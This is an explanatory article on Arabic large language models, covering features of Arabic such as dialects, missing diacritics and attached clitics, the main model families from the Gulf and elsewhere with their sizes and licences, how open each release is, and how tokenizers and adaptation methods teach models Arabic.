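# Arabic-language large language models: which open models exist, where they come from and how well they have been tested

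## Arabic as a language for models, and the terms used to describe them

An Arabic large language model is a program that reads and writes Arabic after training on very large amounts of text. Like the models behind ChatGPT, it produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Universities, companies and state-backed institutes, many of them in the Gulf, have built such models since about 2023. They compete for users with general models from the United States, China and Europe, which handle Arabic among many other languages. Judging which group serves Arabic better requires some knowledge of the language and of the terms used to describe models.

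### One written standard, many spoken dialects

*The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models (ALLMs)* (Al-Khalifa, Durrani et al., 2025) puts the number of native Arabic speakers at more than 422 million, in 27 countries. Their first language is a regional dialect, and they learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) at school. MSA is the formal variety used in newspapers, laws and schoolbooks, and it is much the same from Morocco to Oman. The CAMeL Lab, a research group for Arabic computing at New York University Abu Dhabi, compares the distance between the dialects and MSA to that between the Romance languages and Latin. Linguists call this split between a formal and an everyday language diglossia.

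*Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025), a review of the field, counts about 30 significant dialects. Researchers usually sort them into a few regional groups: Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories) and Maghrebi (North Africa west of Egypt), with Iraqi, Sudanese and Yemeni often listed separately. Even ordinary sentences differ. "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd?* in MSA, *ʿāyiz ēh?* in Cairo, *shū biddak?* in Damascus and *shnū bghīti?* in Casablanca. Classical Arabic, the language of the Quran and older literature, also matters here, mainly because much of the Arabic text available for training is classical or religious.

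People seldom wrote the dialects before social media and messaging. No dialect has an official spelling, so people spell by ear and the same word appears in many forms. Some people also write in Arabizi, which is informal Arabic in Latin letters and digits. The digits stand for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, such as 3 for the throat consonant *ʿayn*, whose Arabic letter looks like a reversed 3, and 7 for a strong *h*. The Cairo sentence above becomes "3ayez eh". To a program that has only processed Arabic script, this is an unrelated string of characters.

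### Vowels that writers leave out

The Arabic alphabet has letters for consonants and long vowels. Optional marks above or below the letters, called diacritics, show short vowels and doubled consonants, but adults mostly read and write without them. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 1–2% of words in news text have a diacritic. The marks are standard in the Quran and fairly common in poetry, where a misreading would matter. They are also standard in teaching material for children, who are still learning to read.

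A rough English parallel would be writing "ltr" for "letter", "later" and "litre" alike. Elgamal and colleagues give the two-letter word من, which is just *m* followed by *n*. Depending on the missing marks it has at least these readings:

| Reading | What the marks would add | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *min* | short *i* after the *m* | from |
| *man* | short *a* after the *m* | who |
| *manna* | short *a*, doubled *n*, final *a* | he granted |
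| *mannun* | short *a*, doubled *n*, final *un* | a favour |

In the last two rows, only the ending distinguishes a verb from a noun, so the marks indicate grammar as well as vocabulary. Longer words are no less ambiguous. *Deep Diacritization* (2020) reports that a program that lists a word's analyses gives at least 13 possible forms for the three letters *ʿ-l-m*, including "he knew" and "he taught".

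Educated readers hardly notice the missing diacritics. According to Elgamal and colleagues, this is because Arabic words follow a limited set of vowel patterns, sentences tend to follow familiar orders, and context settles most of the remaining ambiguity. A language model has the same cues and learns from the same unmarked text. The missing marks matter most in tasks that require them, such as speech synthesis.

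### Words built from many parts

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually three consonants with a core meaning, and a pattern of vowels and extra letters. The root *k-t-b*, which relates to writing, gives *kitāb* ("book"), *kutub* ("books") and *kataba* ("he wrote"). The plural changes the vowels inside the word, roughly as "mouse" becomes "mice", and the CAMeL Lab notes that over half of Arabic plurals are irregular.

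Short function words then attach to the outside with no space or apostrophe. The single written word وبكتابهم, *wa-bi-kitābi-him*, "and with their book", contains a conjunction (*wa*, "and"), a preposition (*bi*, "with"), the noun and a pronoun (*him*, "their"). Of its six vowels, only the long *ā* is written. *Clitics in Arabic Language* (Alotaiby, Foda and Alkharashi, 2010) counts up to four such attachments before the core of a word and three after it, and gives an example of one written word that is a full sentence, *wa-sa-yaktubūna-hā*, "and they will write it".

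The attachments make the vocabulary much larger. In 600 million words of Arabic news text, Alotaiby and colleagues found about 2.2 million distinct written words, against 1.26 million in the same amount of English. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 36,101 dictionary entries could in theory yield up to 3.6 million forms through inflection alone and up to 4.4 billion with attachments. Hardly any of these will ever occur in real text, but a model still has to process many forms that were rare or absent in its training data.

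Splitting words back into their parts is hard because the first letter may be an attachment or part of the word itself. The letters *w-j-d* can be read as *wajada*, "he found", or *wa-jadd*, "and a grandfather". The automatic splitter that Alotaiby and colleagues used wrongly cut the letter *alif* from the front of words, such as the word for "more", over 500,000 times.

*Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tested four language models on MSA news sentences. Each model had to label every word with 14 grammatical features, including attachments, and a word counted as correct only if all 14 were right. Without examples, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 48.4% of words right and Alibaba's Qwen3 got 14.1%. CAMeL Tools, specialised software trained on this kind of labelled text, reached 96.2%. Qwen3 gained 63.9 points when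 its prompt included ten labelled sentences with similar spelling to the test sentence, so much of the initial failure likely came from an unfamiliar labelling scheme. Reda and colleagues instead asked models to produce a specified form of a given word, and found that they still had trouble, mostly with attachments and rare forms. A model can fail such a test and still write fluent Arabic, because it can use common forms when it writes.

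### How developers train a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. The model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion.

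Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model's parameters start out random. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | all tokens before it). K2 Horizon, a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, was pretrained on up to about 22 trillion tokens, according to its developers' paper *Jais 3* (2026).

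Continual pretraining trains an existing model on new text, here mostly Arabic, with the same next-token objective. This takes far less compute than starting over because the model keeps much of what it learned before. The model can also lose some of that earlier learning, so developers usually mix in text from the earlier training.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning (also called "supervised fine-tuning") trains the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. Al-Khalifa and colleagues found that developers of Arabic models often translated public English collections of such examples.

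In preference tuning, people or other models choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers use this stage, among others, to shape tone, refusals and cultural fit. Many recent models go through another round of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

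Reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. It tends to help with mathematics and other multi-step problems but makes each answer slower and more expensive. Some models let the user switch it on or off, so a test score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which setting was used.

### Where a model comes from and how open it is

Some developers train a model for Arabic from scratch, which means they begin with random parameters and choose the pretraining text with Arabic as a main target. The text is rarely all Arabic, partly because there is too little digital Arabic to train a large model. The first Jais models, from Abu Dhabi, combined Arabic with English and computer code, and most other projects have also mixed languages.

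An Arabic-adapted model is another developer's model, built mainly for other languages, that has been trained further in Arabic. *The DALLA Suite*, a set of tools from the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies (ACRPS) in Doha, includes two examples, one based on Google's Gemma 2 and one on Meta's Llama 3.1. The term "Arabic-centric" covers both adapted models and those trained from scratch for Arabic. Multilingual models, such as Qwen3.5, which covers 201 languages and dialects, include Arabic but are not built mainly for it.

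The distinction between models trained from scratch and adapted models is less sharp than the terms suggest. The Jais name covers both kinds, since Jais 2 was trained from scratch and Jais 3 was adapted from K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon had itself already been trained on Arabic, which was the second-largest of the 17 languages in the multilingual part of its pretraining text. When an adapted model does well on an Arabic test, some of its ability may therefore come from the model it started from.

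A model's openness is separate from its origin. Users can reach the most closed models only through an app or an API (a connection through which their own software sends text to the company's servers). They see only the model's answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so researchers can run it on their own machines, repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, or train it further.

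To repeat a model's training, an outsider needs the data, code and settings, not only open weights. ACRPS presents its tools as a response to the lack of a complete open toolchain for Arabic. Without access to the training data, outsiders can also rarely rule out that a model saw the test questions during training. Releases that include more than the weights differ in how much they include. The makers of Jais 3 published its weights from every training stage, its code, data recipes and training logs, but only samples of the training data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (Arabov, 2026) cites an earlier survey's finding that access to data and weights varies widely across the field.

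### Many speakers, limited text

Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it lacks usable data, however many people speak it. Usable data means digital text for pretraining, good question-and-answer pairs for instruction tuning, preference data that fits the culture, and test sets. Al-Khalifa and colleagues describe shortages of Arabic data for all three training stages and point out that much Arabic writing has never been digitized.

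*Jais 3* classes Arabic as a whole as "medium-resource". That seems about right, though the term has no fixed threshold and ACRPS describes the situation more pessimistically. MSA has news archives, an Arabic Wikipedia, books and a large body of religious text, which is far more than most languages have, though far less than English. The supply is also unbalanced, because so much of it is classical, religious or news prose. The Jais developers ran out of natural Arabic text long before they had filled their training budget, and made up much of the difference with translated and machine-generated text.

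Most of the available Arabic data is in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and many dialects have very little. Arabov sorted 7,120 research papers on Arabic language technology by task and dialect, and found little work on summarisation in Maghrebi, Iraqi and Sudanese Arabic or on automatic recognition of Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic. The number of papers is only a rough guide to how much data exists, but a task that nobody has studied usually has no test set either. The shortage also varies by task. Morocco and Algeria are among the most studied countries in sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), even though there is so little work on Maghrebi summarisation. A developer can truthfully list Arabic as a supported language when its model handles only MSA, so a Sudanese user who types the way she talks may find the model of little use.

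## Which Arabic models exist, who made them and how large they are

Developers have released at least twelve families of Arabic-centric models since 2023. The table below lists them, followed by the three multilingual families that researchers most often test against them. *Jais 2* (2026) and *Jais 3* are the developers' own papers on the Jais models. Sizes and origins for most of the others come from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Arabic Language and its Dialects* (Mashaabi, Al-Khalifa and Al-Khalifa, 2024) and *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), which presents a grammar test and also lists the main models. Dates are those of the first paper or announcement. "Open weights" means that anyone can download at least one version.

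| Model | Developer | Date | Sizes | Starting point | Release and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | Inception and MBZUAI (UAE), Cerebras (US) | 2023 | 13B, 30B | From scratch | Open weights |
| Jais-adapted | Inception (UAE) and partners | 2024 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2 | Open weights; Apache 2.0 for the 7B chat version |
| Jais 2 | MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras | December 2025 | 8B, 70B | From scratch | Open weights, licence allows commercial use; chat app |
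| Jais 3 | MBZUAI, Inception42 (UAE), Cerebras | October 2026 | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B, 375B | K2 Horizon | Open weights, Apache 2.0; also checkpoints, code, logs and a data sample |
| ALLaM | National Center for AI (Saudi Arabia) | 2024 | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | 7B from scratch; 13B and 70B from Llama 2 | Open weights for a 7B preview |
| Fanar 1 | Qatar Computing Research Institute | 2025 | 7B, 9B | 7B from scratch; 9B from Gemma 2 | Open weights for the 9B |
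| Fanar 2 | Qatar Computing Research Institute | 2026 | 27B | Gemma 3 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon Arabic | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | May 2025 | 7B | Falcon 3 | Online playground; download unclear |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | Technology Innovation Institute | January 2026 | 3B, 7B, 34B | Falcon-H1 | Download unclear |
| Falcon-Emirati | Technology Innovation Institute | October 2026 | 7B | A Falcon model | Download unclear |
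| AceGPT | Research groups in Shenzhen (China) and at KAUST (Saudi Arabia) | 2023 | 7B, 13B | Llama 2 | Open weights |
| Command R7B Arabic | Cohere (Canada) | 2025 | 7B | Command R7B | Open weights, non-commercial use |
| Mistral Saba | Mistral (France) | February 2025 | 24B | Not published | API |
| Atlas-Chat | MBZUAI | 2024 | 2B, 9B | Gemma 2 | Open weights |
| Nile-Chat | MBZUAI | 2025 | 4B, 12B | Gemma 3 | Open weights |
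| Hala | KAUST | 2025 | 350M, 700M, 1.2B, 9B | Existing small models | Open weights |
| Yehia | Navid-AI | 2025 | 7B | ALLaM 7B | Open weights |
| granite-4.0-h-3b-ar | IBM (US) | by October 2026 | 3B | Granite 4.0 | Open weights |
| *Qwen* | Alibaba (China) | – | 2B to 397B in recent Arabic tests | Multilingual | Many open weights; "Plus" versions by API |
| *Gemma* | Google (US) | – | 2B to 31B in recent Arabic tests | Multilingual | Open weights |
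| *Llama* | Meta (US) | – | 8B and 70B most often | Multilingual | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and KAUST is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, near Jeddah.

### Four generations of Jais

Jais-adapted followed the first Jais models in 2024, and its developers made it by training Meta's Llama 2 models further in Arabic. Sources disagree about the size of the largest early Jais model. Zbib and colleagues list a 70B Jais among the models trained from scratch, but *Jais 3* gives 30B as the largest size in the first generation, and *Jais 2* describes its own 70B as the largest open Arabic-centric model trained from scratch. The older 70B is therefore most likely the adapted version of Llama 2, whose largest size was also 70B.

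Jais 2 marks a return to training from scratch, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model also powers a chat app for the web and phones. Cerebras, an American chip company, hosts the app on its own hardware, where the model generates up to 2,000 tokens per second.

*Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the arrival of Jais 3, a family of six models, on 24 October 2026. The largest has 375B parameters and is, to its developers' knowledge, the largest open Arabic-centric model so far. Four of the models, ranging from 0.9B to 32B, are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process each token. The other two, at 36B and 375B, use a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. Each layer of the 375B model contains 192 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks eight of them for each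 token. One further expert is always active. The 375B model therefore uses only about 23 billion parameters per token, and the 36B model uses about 4 billion.

The large model therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but the computer still has to hold all the experts in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 375 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, which requires at least ten of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) that university groups often use for experiments. The 0.9B model needs about 2 gigabytes and can run on a phone.

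Size labels are only roughly comparable, even within the Jais line. The Jais 3 labels follow K2 Horizon's convention of not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. In the 7B model, a table stores 4,096 numbers for each of 250,624 tokens, which adds about 1.03 billion parameters. The whole model has about 8 billion parameters if it uses one table for both directions, or 9 billion if it uses two. *Jais 2* gives dimensions that imply about 8.1 billion parameters for its 8B model, including the tables. "Jais-3-7B" is therefore about as large as "Jais-2-8B", and possibly larger.

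The generations also differ in how much text they can process at once. Jais 2 accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for a long article. Jais 3 accepts 512,000 tokens in all sizes except the smallest, which accepts 128,000.

### Which versions anyone can download

Zbib and colleagues list four sizes of ALLaM, from 7B to 70B, but the larger versions are probably available only as a service. When they tested 35 models, the ALLaM they included was the 7B "preview", and the Jais 3 team used the same one. That team compared its own models with open models of up to 550 billion parameters, so it would probably have included ALLaM 70B if the model could be downloaded. HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched a chat app in August 2025 that runs on the 34B version.

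Most outside test results for "ALLaM" therefore describe its smallest model. The developers' own results are best for the 70B model, which led most of their Arabic tests, according to Mashaabi and colleagues. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those tests and have little evidence about the model that users of the Saudi app get.

Fanar has become more open. It began as an online platform that also handled speech, generated images and looked up Islamic sources. Mashaabi and colleagues, whose data end in February 2025, rated its weights as closed. Since then other researchers have run the 9B model themselves. *ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of how well models explain grammatical errors, lists the 27B Fanar 2 as open-weight under Apache 2.0.

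It is unclear whether the Arabic Falcon models can be downloaded. A newsletter item, *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*, pointed readers to an online playground for Falcon Arabic. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* reported that all Falcon models are open source under TII's own licence, but this may not include the Arabic version. Falcon-H1-Arabic comes in 3B, 7B and 34B versions, according to Techmgzn's *UAE-Built Falcon-H1 Arabic Leads LLM Benchmarks*. *Jais 3* describes Falcon-H1-Arabic but tests the general Falcon-H1 models of the same three sizes instead. The simplest explanation is that the Arabic models could not be downloaded, though there may have been other reasons.

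Alsuwaidi (2026) introduced Falcon-Emirati, the newest member of the family, on 6 October in *Falcon-Emirati*. Al Ittihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes it as a 7B model for the vocabulary, idioms and culture of the Emirati dialect.

Mistral Saba, a commercial product, and Huawei's Arabic model have no technical papers, so Mashaabi and colleagues left them out of their survey. Huawei announced its model at 100 billion parameters. Surveys based on research papers therefore undercount commercial models, some of which are larger than most models with papers.

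Multilingual model families mix open and closed versions under one name. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) used two Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and a third, Qwen3.6-Plus, that is subject to Alibaba's cloud terms. A claim that "Qwen" did well in Arabic therefore means little without the exact version. Google says Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, including Arabic, but that count doesn't measure how well the model handles Arabic.

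### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0, the most permissive licence in the table, lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright and licence notices. Meta's Llama licence also permits most commercial use, but with conditions such as a separate agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Cohere lets people download Command R7B Arabic for non-commercial purposes only, so a business that wants to use it must reach an agreement with the company.

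Adapted models can inherit license conditions from the original model. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* lists the 7B Jais-adapted chat model under Apache 2.0, but that model was adapted from Llama 2, and Meta requires anyone who passes on a Llama 2 derivative to include Meta's terms. A company building a product on the model should probably check both sets of terms.

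### Gulf governments and their foreign partners

Public institutions in three Gulf states made most of the models in the table. MBZUAI is a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. The National Center for AI is part of the Saudi government's data and AI authority. The Qatar Computing Research Institute belongs to Doha's Hamad Bin Khalifa University, a member of the state-backed Qatar Foundation.

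Prestige is clearly part of the motive. In The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*, the council's secretary general says he is proud that the Arab world's best language model "was built in the UAE". Despite official backing, the Falcon line had far fewer users than Meta's models in 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*. The same article reports that Falcon led a prominent ranking of open models in 2023 but had since dropped out of its top 500.

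The developers rarely publish budgets, but their hardware gives some idea of the scale. Mashaabi and colleagues collected these figures:

| Model | Hardware used for training |
|---|---|
| ALLaM | 128 to 1,024 A100 GPUs, 5 million GPU-hours |
| Fanar 1 | 168 H100 GPUs |
| AceGPT | 24 A100 GPUs |
| Atlas-Chat | 8 A100 GPUs |

Five million GPU-hours would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 200 days. Few university departments could pay for that, which largely explains why governments dominate the field. The gap between ALLaM and AceGPT is also partly due to method, because AceGPT needed only continual pretraining, which is cheaper.

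Among foreign companies, Cerebras has been a partner in the Jais project since the first model. AceGPT and two of the ALLaM sizes started from Meta's Llama 2, while the 9B Fanar 1, Fanar 2, Atlas-Chat and Nile-Chat started from versions of Google's Gemma. Cohere, Mistral and IBM made their own Arabic models. Cohere's is aimed at businesses, and its developers concentrated on keeping answers faithful to documents the user supplies.

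The two Abu Dhabi institutes now depend less on American base models. MBZUAI adapted Jais 3 from its own K2 Horizon, and the Technology Innovation Institute adapted its Arabic models from its own general Falcon models. However, the developers trained Jais 3 to do office work with Arabic files by having it imitate recorded work by MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open model.

Al-Khalifa and colleagues criticise the lack of cooperation between Arab countries, which they contrast with EuroLLM, a joint European project for the languages of the European Union. They propose a pan-Arab consortium that would share data and computing. The table partly supports their criticism. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have each paid for at least one general Arabic model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the UAE has paid for several. The teams behind these models all had to collect and clean much the same scarce Arabic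 text. But separate projects have let developers try different methods side by side, and a single consortium might have tried fewer.

Al-Khalifa and colleagues also found that few Arabic models move from research into wide commercial use, with ALLaM and Jais as exceptions. They blame the cost of computing, the difficulty of connecting a model to a company's existing systems, and the lack of agreed tests for real-world use.

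### What smaller groups add

Before 2023, university groups built most Arabic language models. AraBERT, from 2020, has 110 million parameters and sorts or labels text instead of writing it. Most of the models Mashaabi and colleagues surveyed are of this type, often built for a single dialect or for one field, such as law or poetry. Such models remain useful for narrow jobs like detecting abusive posts and cost very little to run.

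Small groups that make text-generating models mostly fine-tune ones that larger institutions have released. Hala is a set of small models that KAUST trained on machine-generated Arabic and English examples. Yehia is a further-tuned version of the 7B ALLaM. Yehia and ALLaM had the same average score on Zbib and colleagues' 150-question grammar test, so the extra tuning made no overall difference there, though it may have helped elsewhere. AraStories, a Llama 2 model for writing stories in Moroccan, Egyptian and standard Arabic, took at most 17.5 hours to train on one GPU.

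This kind of work depends on open weights. Yehia, for example, could not exist if the Saudi centre had offered ALLaM only through an app. Small groups also write many of the tests. Five linguists at the American University of Beirut wrote the questions for AraLingBench, and the researchers who ran it came from KAUST and the same university.

The two best-known dialect models, Atlas-Chat for Moroccan Arabic and Nile-Chat for Egyptian Arabic, both come from MBZUAI. Their first author, Guokan Shang, is also a core contributor to Jais 3.

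### How a survey rated openness

Mashaabi and colleagues rated each model as open, partial or closed on twelve points. Six concern what the developers released, four concern documentation, and two concern ways of accessing the model. They took the scheme from a study of European models and the EU's AI Act because they found no comparable rules in Arabic-speaking countries. Their ratings for the best-known chat models on eight of the points were:

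| | Jais (2023) | AceGPT | ALLaM | Fanar 1 | Atlas-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | open | partial | closed | closed | partial |
| Pretraining data | partial | open | partial | partial | open |
| Base weights | open | open | closed | closed | open |
| Instruction-tuning data | partial | partial | partial | partial | open |
| Instruction-tuned weights | open | open | open | closed | closed |
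| Licence | open | open | open | closed | closed |
| Documentation of the code | closed | partial | closed | closed | closed |
| Model card | open | open | open | closed | open |

Of the 36 models in the survey, 16 had fully open code, 17 had fully open training data, 16 had a licence and 12 had a complete model card, a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses and known weaknesses. These totals mostly reflect the small university models. Of the five chat models in the table, only Jais had fully open code, and none had fully documented code.

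Some of the survey's individual ratings are doubtful. Its text names only Jais and AceGPT as having released instruction-tuned weights, but its table also credits ALLaM and one other model. The survey rates Atlas-Chat as closed on this point, although its developers made it by instruction tuning and its weights are public. Later releases have made Fanar's ratings out of date. The survey is more reliable in its broad finding that developers of Arabic models often share weights and an outline of their method, but seldom the full training code, the datasets or details of how they tuned the training process. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building another Arabic model, supports this finding.

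Mashaabi and colleagues borrow the word "openwashing" to describe developers who publish a model's weights and call it open but do not disclose how they made it. The word would be too harsh for Jais 2, whose long paper explains the design and data in detail. Without the material itself, though, readers have to trust that the description is complete.

### What Jais 3 released beyond its weights

Jais 3 goes much further than any earlier model in the Jais line. The developers published:

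- the final weights of all six models, and the weights as they stood after each training stage;
- the code for pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning;
- the data recipes, which list what went into the training mixture and in what proportions, and a sample of the data itself;
- the training settings and logs, which show how each run progressed;
- corrected versions of the Arabic tests they used, with every question they removed and the reasons for removing it;
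- their scoring code, and software that lets users speak to the model.

The weights, training code and corrected tests are under Apache 2.0. The data sample keeps the licences of its sources. The list of releases gives no licence for the logs or the scoring code, so it is unclear how far others may reuse them.

The following comparison shows what the additional material makes possible:

| What an outsider may want to do | With final weights only | With the Jais 3 release |
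|---|---|---|
| Run the model and test it | Yes | Yes, with the developers' own scoring code |
| Train it further | From the finished model | From any stage |
| Find out what one training stage changed | No | Yes, by testing the model before and after that stage |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | No | Only within the sample |
| Repeat the training exactly | No | No, because most of the data is missing |

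The weights from each training stage are probably the most valuable addition for researchers. Jais 3, for example, responds that it does not know an answer far more often than most models when its reasoning mode is set to high effort. Its developers did not work out which part of the training caused this. Anyone with enough computing power can now test the weights from each stage on the same questions to find where the behaviour appears, whereas the final weights alone would only let them confirm that it exists.

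The base model, K2 Horizon, is also open. Its developers released the code, logs, weights from several points in training, and the data or data recipes. Researchers can therefore trace much of the Arabic model's training, from random parameters to the finished model. This is rarely possible with models adapted from Llama or Gemma.

The recipe and sample are enough to build a similar training mixture, but not the same one, because the rest of the data is missing. The developers also reported results on a test of 220 office tasks, which they wrote based on real Arabic documents. They had not published the tasks when the paper came out, so nobody else can check those results for now.

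## How a model is taught Arabic

Largely the same developers built Jais 2 and Jais 3 within a year of each other, using different methods. They trained Jais 2 from random parameters on about 2.2 trillion tokens. For Jais 3, they started with the finished K2 Horizon models and trained them on about 200 billion more tokens. Jais-adapted and ALLaM use an intermediate method, adding Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of a mainly English model. The methods differ partly because each base model splits Arabic words into tokens differently.

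### Tokens per word

Developers fix the vocabulary before training, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Words frequent in the sample end up as single tokens. An Arabic letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding, so a tokenizer built from a sample with hardly any Arabic may split the eight-letter word وبكتابهم ("and with their book") into as many as 16 tokens.

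The sample therefore matters a great deal. According to *Jais 2*, the sample for that model's tokenizer was 31% Arabic, 21% English and 21% French, with some German, Spanish, Hindi, Italian and computer code. The resulting vocabulary has 150,272 tokens. K2 Horizon's vocabulary has 250,624 tokens and was built from a sample that was about a quarter Arabic.

*Jais 3* gives a figure for the effect. The tokenizer cl100k, which OpenAI built for GPT-4, needs 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, and the K2 Horizon tokenizer needs 1.86. In the 8,192 tokens that Jais 2 can process at once (its context window), the two tokenizers would fit:

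- cl100k: 8,192 ÷ 4.17 ≈ 1,960 Arabic words
- K2 Horizon: 8,192 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 4,400 Arabic words

A model with the second tokenizer can read a document more than twice as long, and it needs fewer than half as many steps to write an answer of the same length. The ratio varies with the text, since dialect spellings and diacritics produce rarer strings of characters.

A larger vocabulary also makes a model bigger, which matters most for small models. The full vocabulary of 250,624 tokens would add about 385 million parameters to the smallest K2 Horizon model, which has only 880 million elsewhere in its network. Its developers used 64,256 tokens instead, which cuts the token table to 99 million parameters. Because a smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens, the main Jais 3 training text comes to 233.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 201.5 billion for the others.

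### Training from scratch

Jais 2's developers had 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They could not train a 70B model several times to find the best mixture, so they ran 56 trials on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The two mixtures they kept for further testing were only 20% and 8% Arabic.

*Jais 2* reports that, with a fixed amount of training, one Arabic token for every two English ones worked well. That ratio would have left some of the Arabic text unused, so the developers tried higher shares of Arabic on a 6.7B model and chose about one Arabic token for every 1.5 English ones. Jais 2 was trained from scratch on a final mixture of 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text.

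The developers kept so much English partly because a model can apply in one language what it has learned in another. They chose their English web text by its effect on Arabic. Of three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on a different English collection, the best scored 41.4% on a set of Arabic tests, and the others scored 40.7% and 40.8%. The lead was small, and a different collection did best at 590 million parameters.

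In the last tenth of training, the developers changed the mixture to include more of their best material. They tried four alternatives on a 2.7B model. A mixture with 80% Arabic raised the Arabic average from 42.5% to 43.0% but lowered the English average by half a point. They chose one with 20% Arabic and 40% mathematics, which raised both averages by about 0.2 points or less. It scored 2.4% in mathematics, against 3.4% for the original mixture, even though it contained twice as much mathematics. Differences this small are weak evidence of which mixture is best, and the mathematics scores are probably low because such a small model could barely solve the problems.

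The curated dialect text for Jais 2 covers 17 varieties but has only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic total. The general web text presumably contains some dialect too. After pretraining, the developers made two more passes over new specialist and synthetic material, mixed in equal parts with text from the original training.

### Adding Arabic tokens to an existing model

Llama 2, the base of Jais-adapted and the larger ALLaM models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, very few of them Arabic. Developers can train a second tokenizer on Arabic text and add its tokens to this vocabulary. Each new token needs a row in the table that turns tokens into numbers and another in the part of the model that predicts the next token.

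These rows need starting values. Random values would send meaningless input through a model that otherwise works, and the large errors early in training could damage what it already knows. A common solution is to average the rows of the *k* pieces into which the old tokenizer cut the same word:

*e*(new token) = [*e*(piece 1) + … + *e*(piece *k*)] / *k*

This is only a rough start, because an average ignores the order of the pieces. *Kitāb* ("book") and *kātib* ("writer") have the same four written letters in a different order. If the old tokenizer cut both words into single letters, both new tokens would start with identical values, and training would have to separate them. Other methods use bilingual word lists to give the Arabic word for "book" starting values close to the existing ones for the English word.

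According to *Jais 3*, the developers of Jais-adapted aligned the new rows with the rest of the model after the expansion, and only then trained the whole model on Arabic and English. Developers typically freeze everything except the table during this kind of alignment. Jais-adapted improved a lot in Arabic, and its average English score stayed the same or rose. Swallow, a similar project for Japanese, improved in Japanese but got worse in English, so the method doesn't always preserve a model's ability in its first language. ALLaM's developers also added new tokens and trained the model on both Arabic and English.

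ACRPS's tools replace tokens from unwanted languages, such as Russian in a model meant only for Arabic and English, with Arabic tokens. This keeps the table and the model the same size, but the model can no longer process the removed languages efficiently. ACRPS adapted its Gemma and Llama models this way with a small collection of books, school curricula, Wikipedia and classical texts.

Its tools can also split Arabic words into their grammatical parts before training, so that a noun appears in the same form whether or not "and" or "their" is attached to it. This increased the collection from 3.7 billion tokens to 5.8 billion. ACRPS reports that the adapted models' answers to a survey of social values moved closer to those of Arab countries. That result doesn't show how well the models write Arabic, or whether the splitting was worth the extra tokens.

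### Adapting K2 Horizon without new tokens

The Jais 3 developers kept K2 Horizon's tokenizer unchanged because it already handles Arabic well. They started from the finished K2 Horizon chat models, which could already follow instructions, reason and use tools. Most adaptations instead start from a model that has only been pretrained, and add instruction tuning later. *Jais 3* acknowledges that further training can erode a chat model's existing abilities, and cites research in which even harmless extra training weakened a model's safety behaviour.

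The main stage covers 201.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate then falls to a tenth of that value during a "cooldown" of 3.5 billion tokens. Nearly half of the cooldown text is chat conversations, and another sixth is Arabic Wikipedia.

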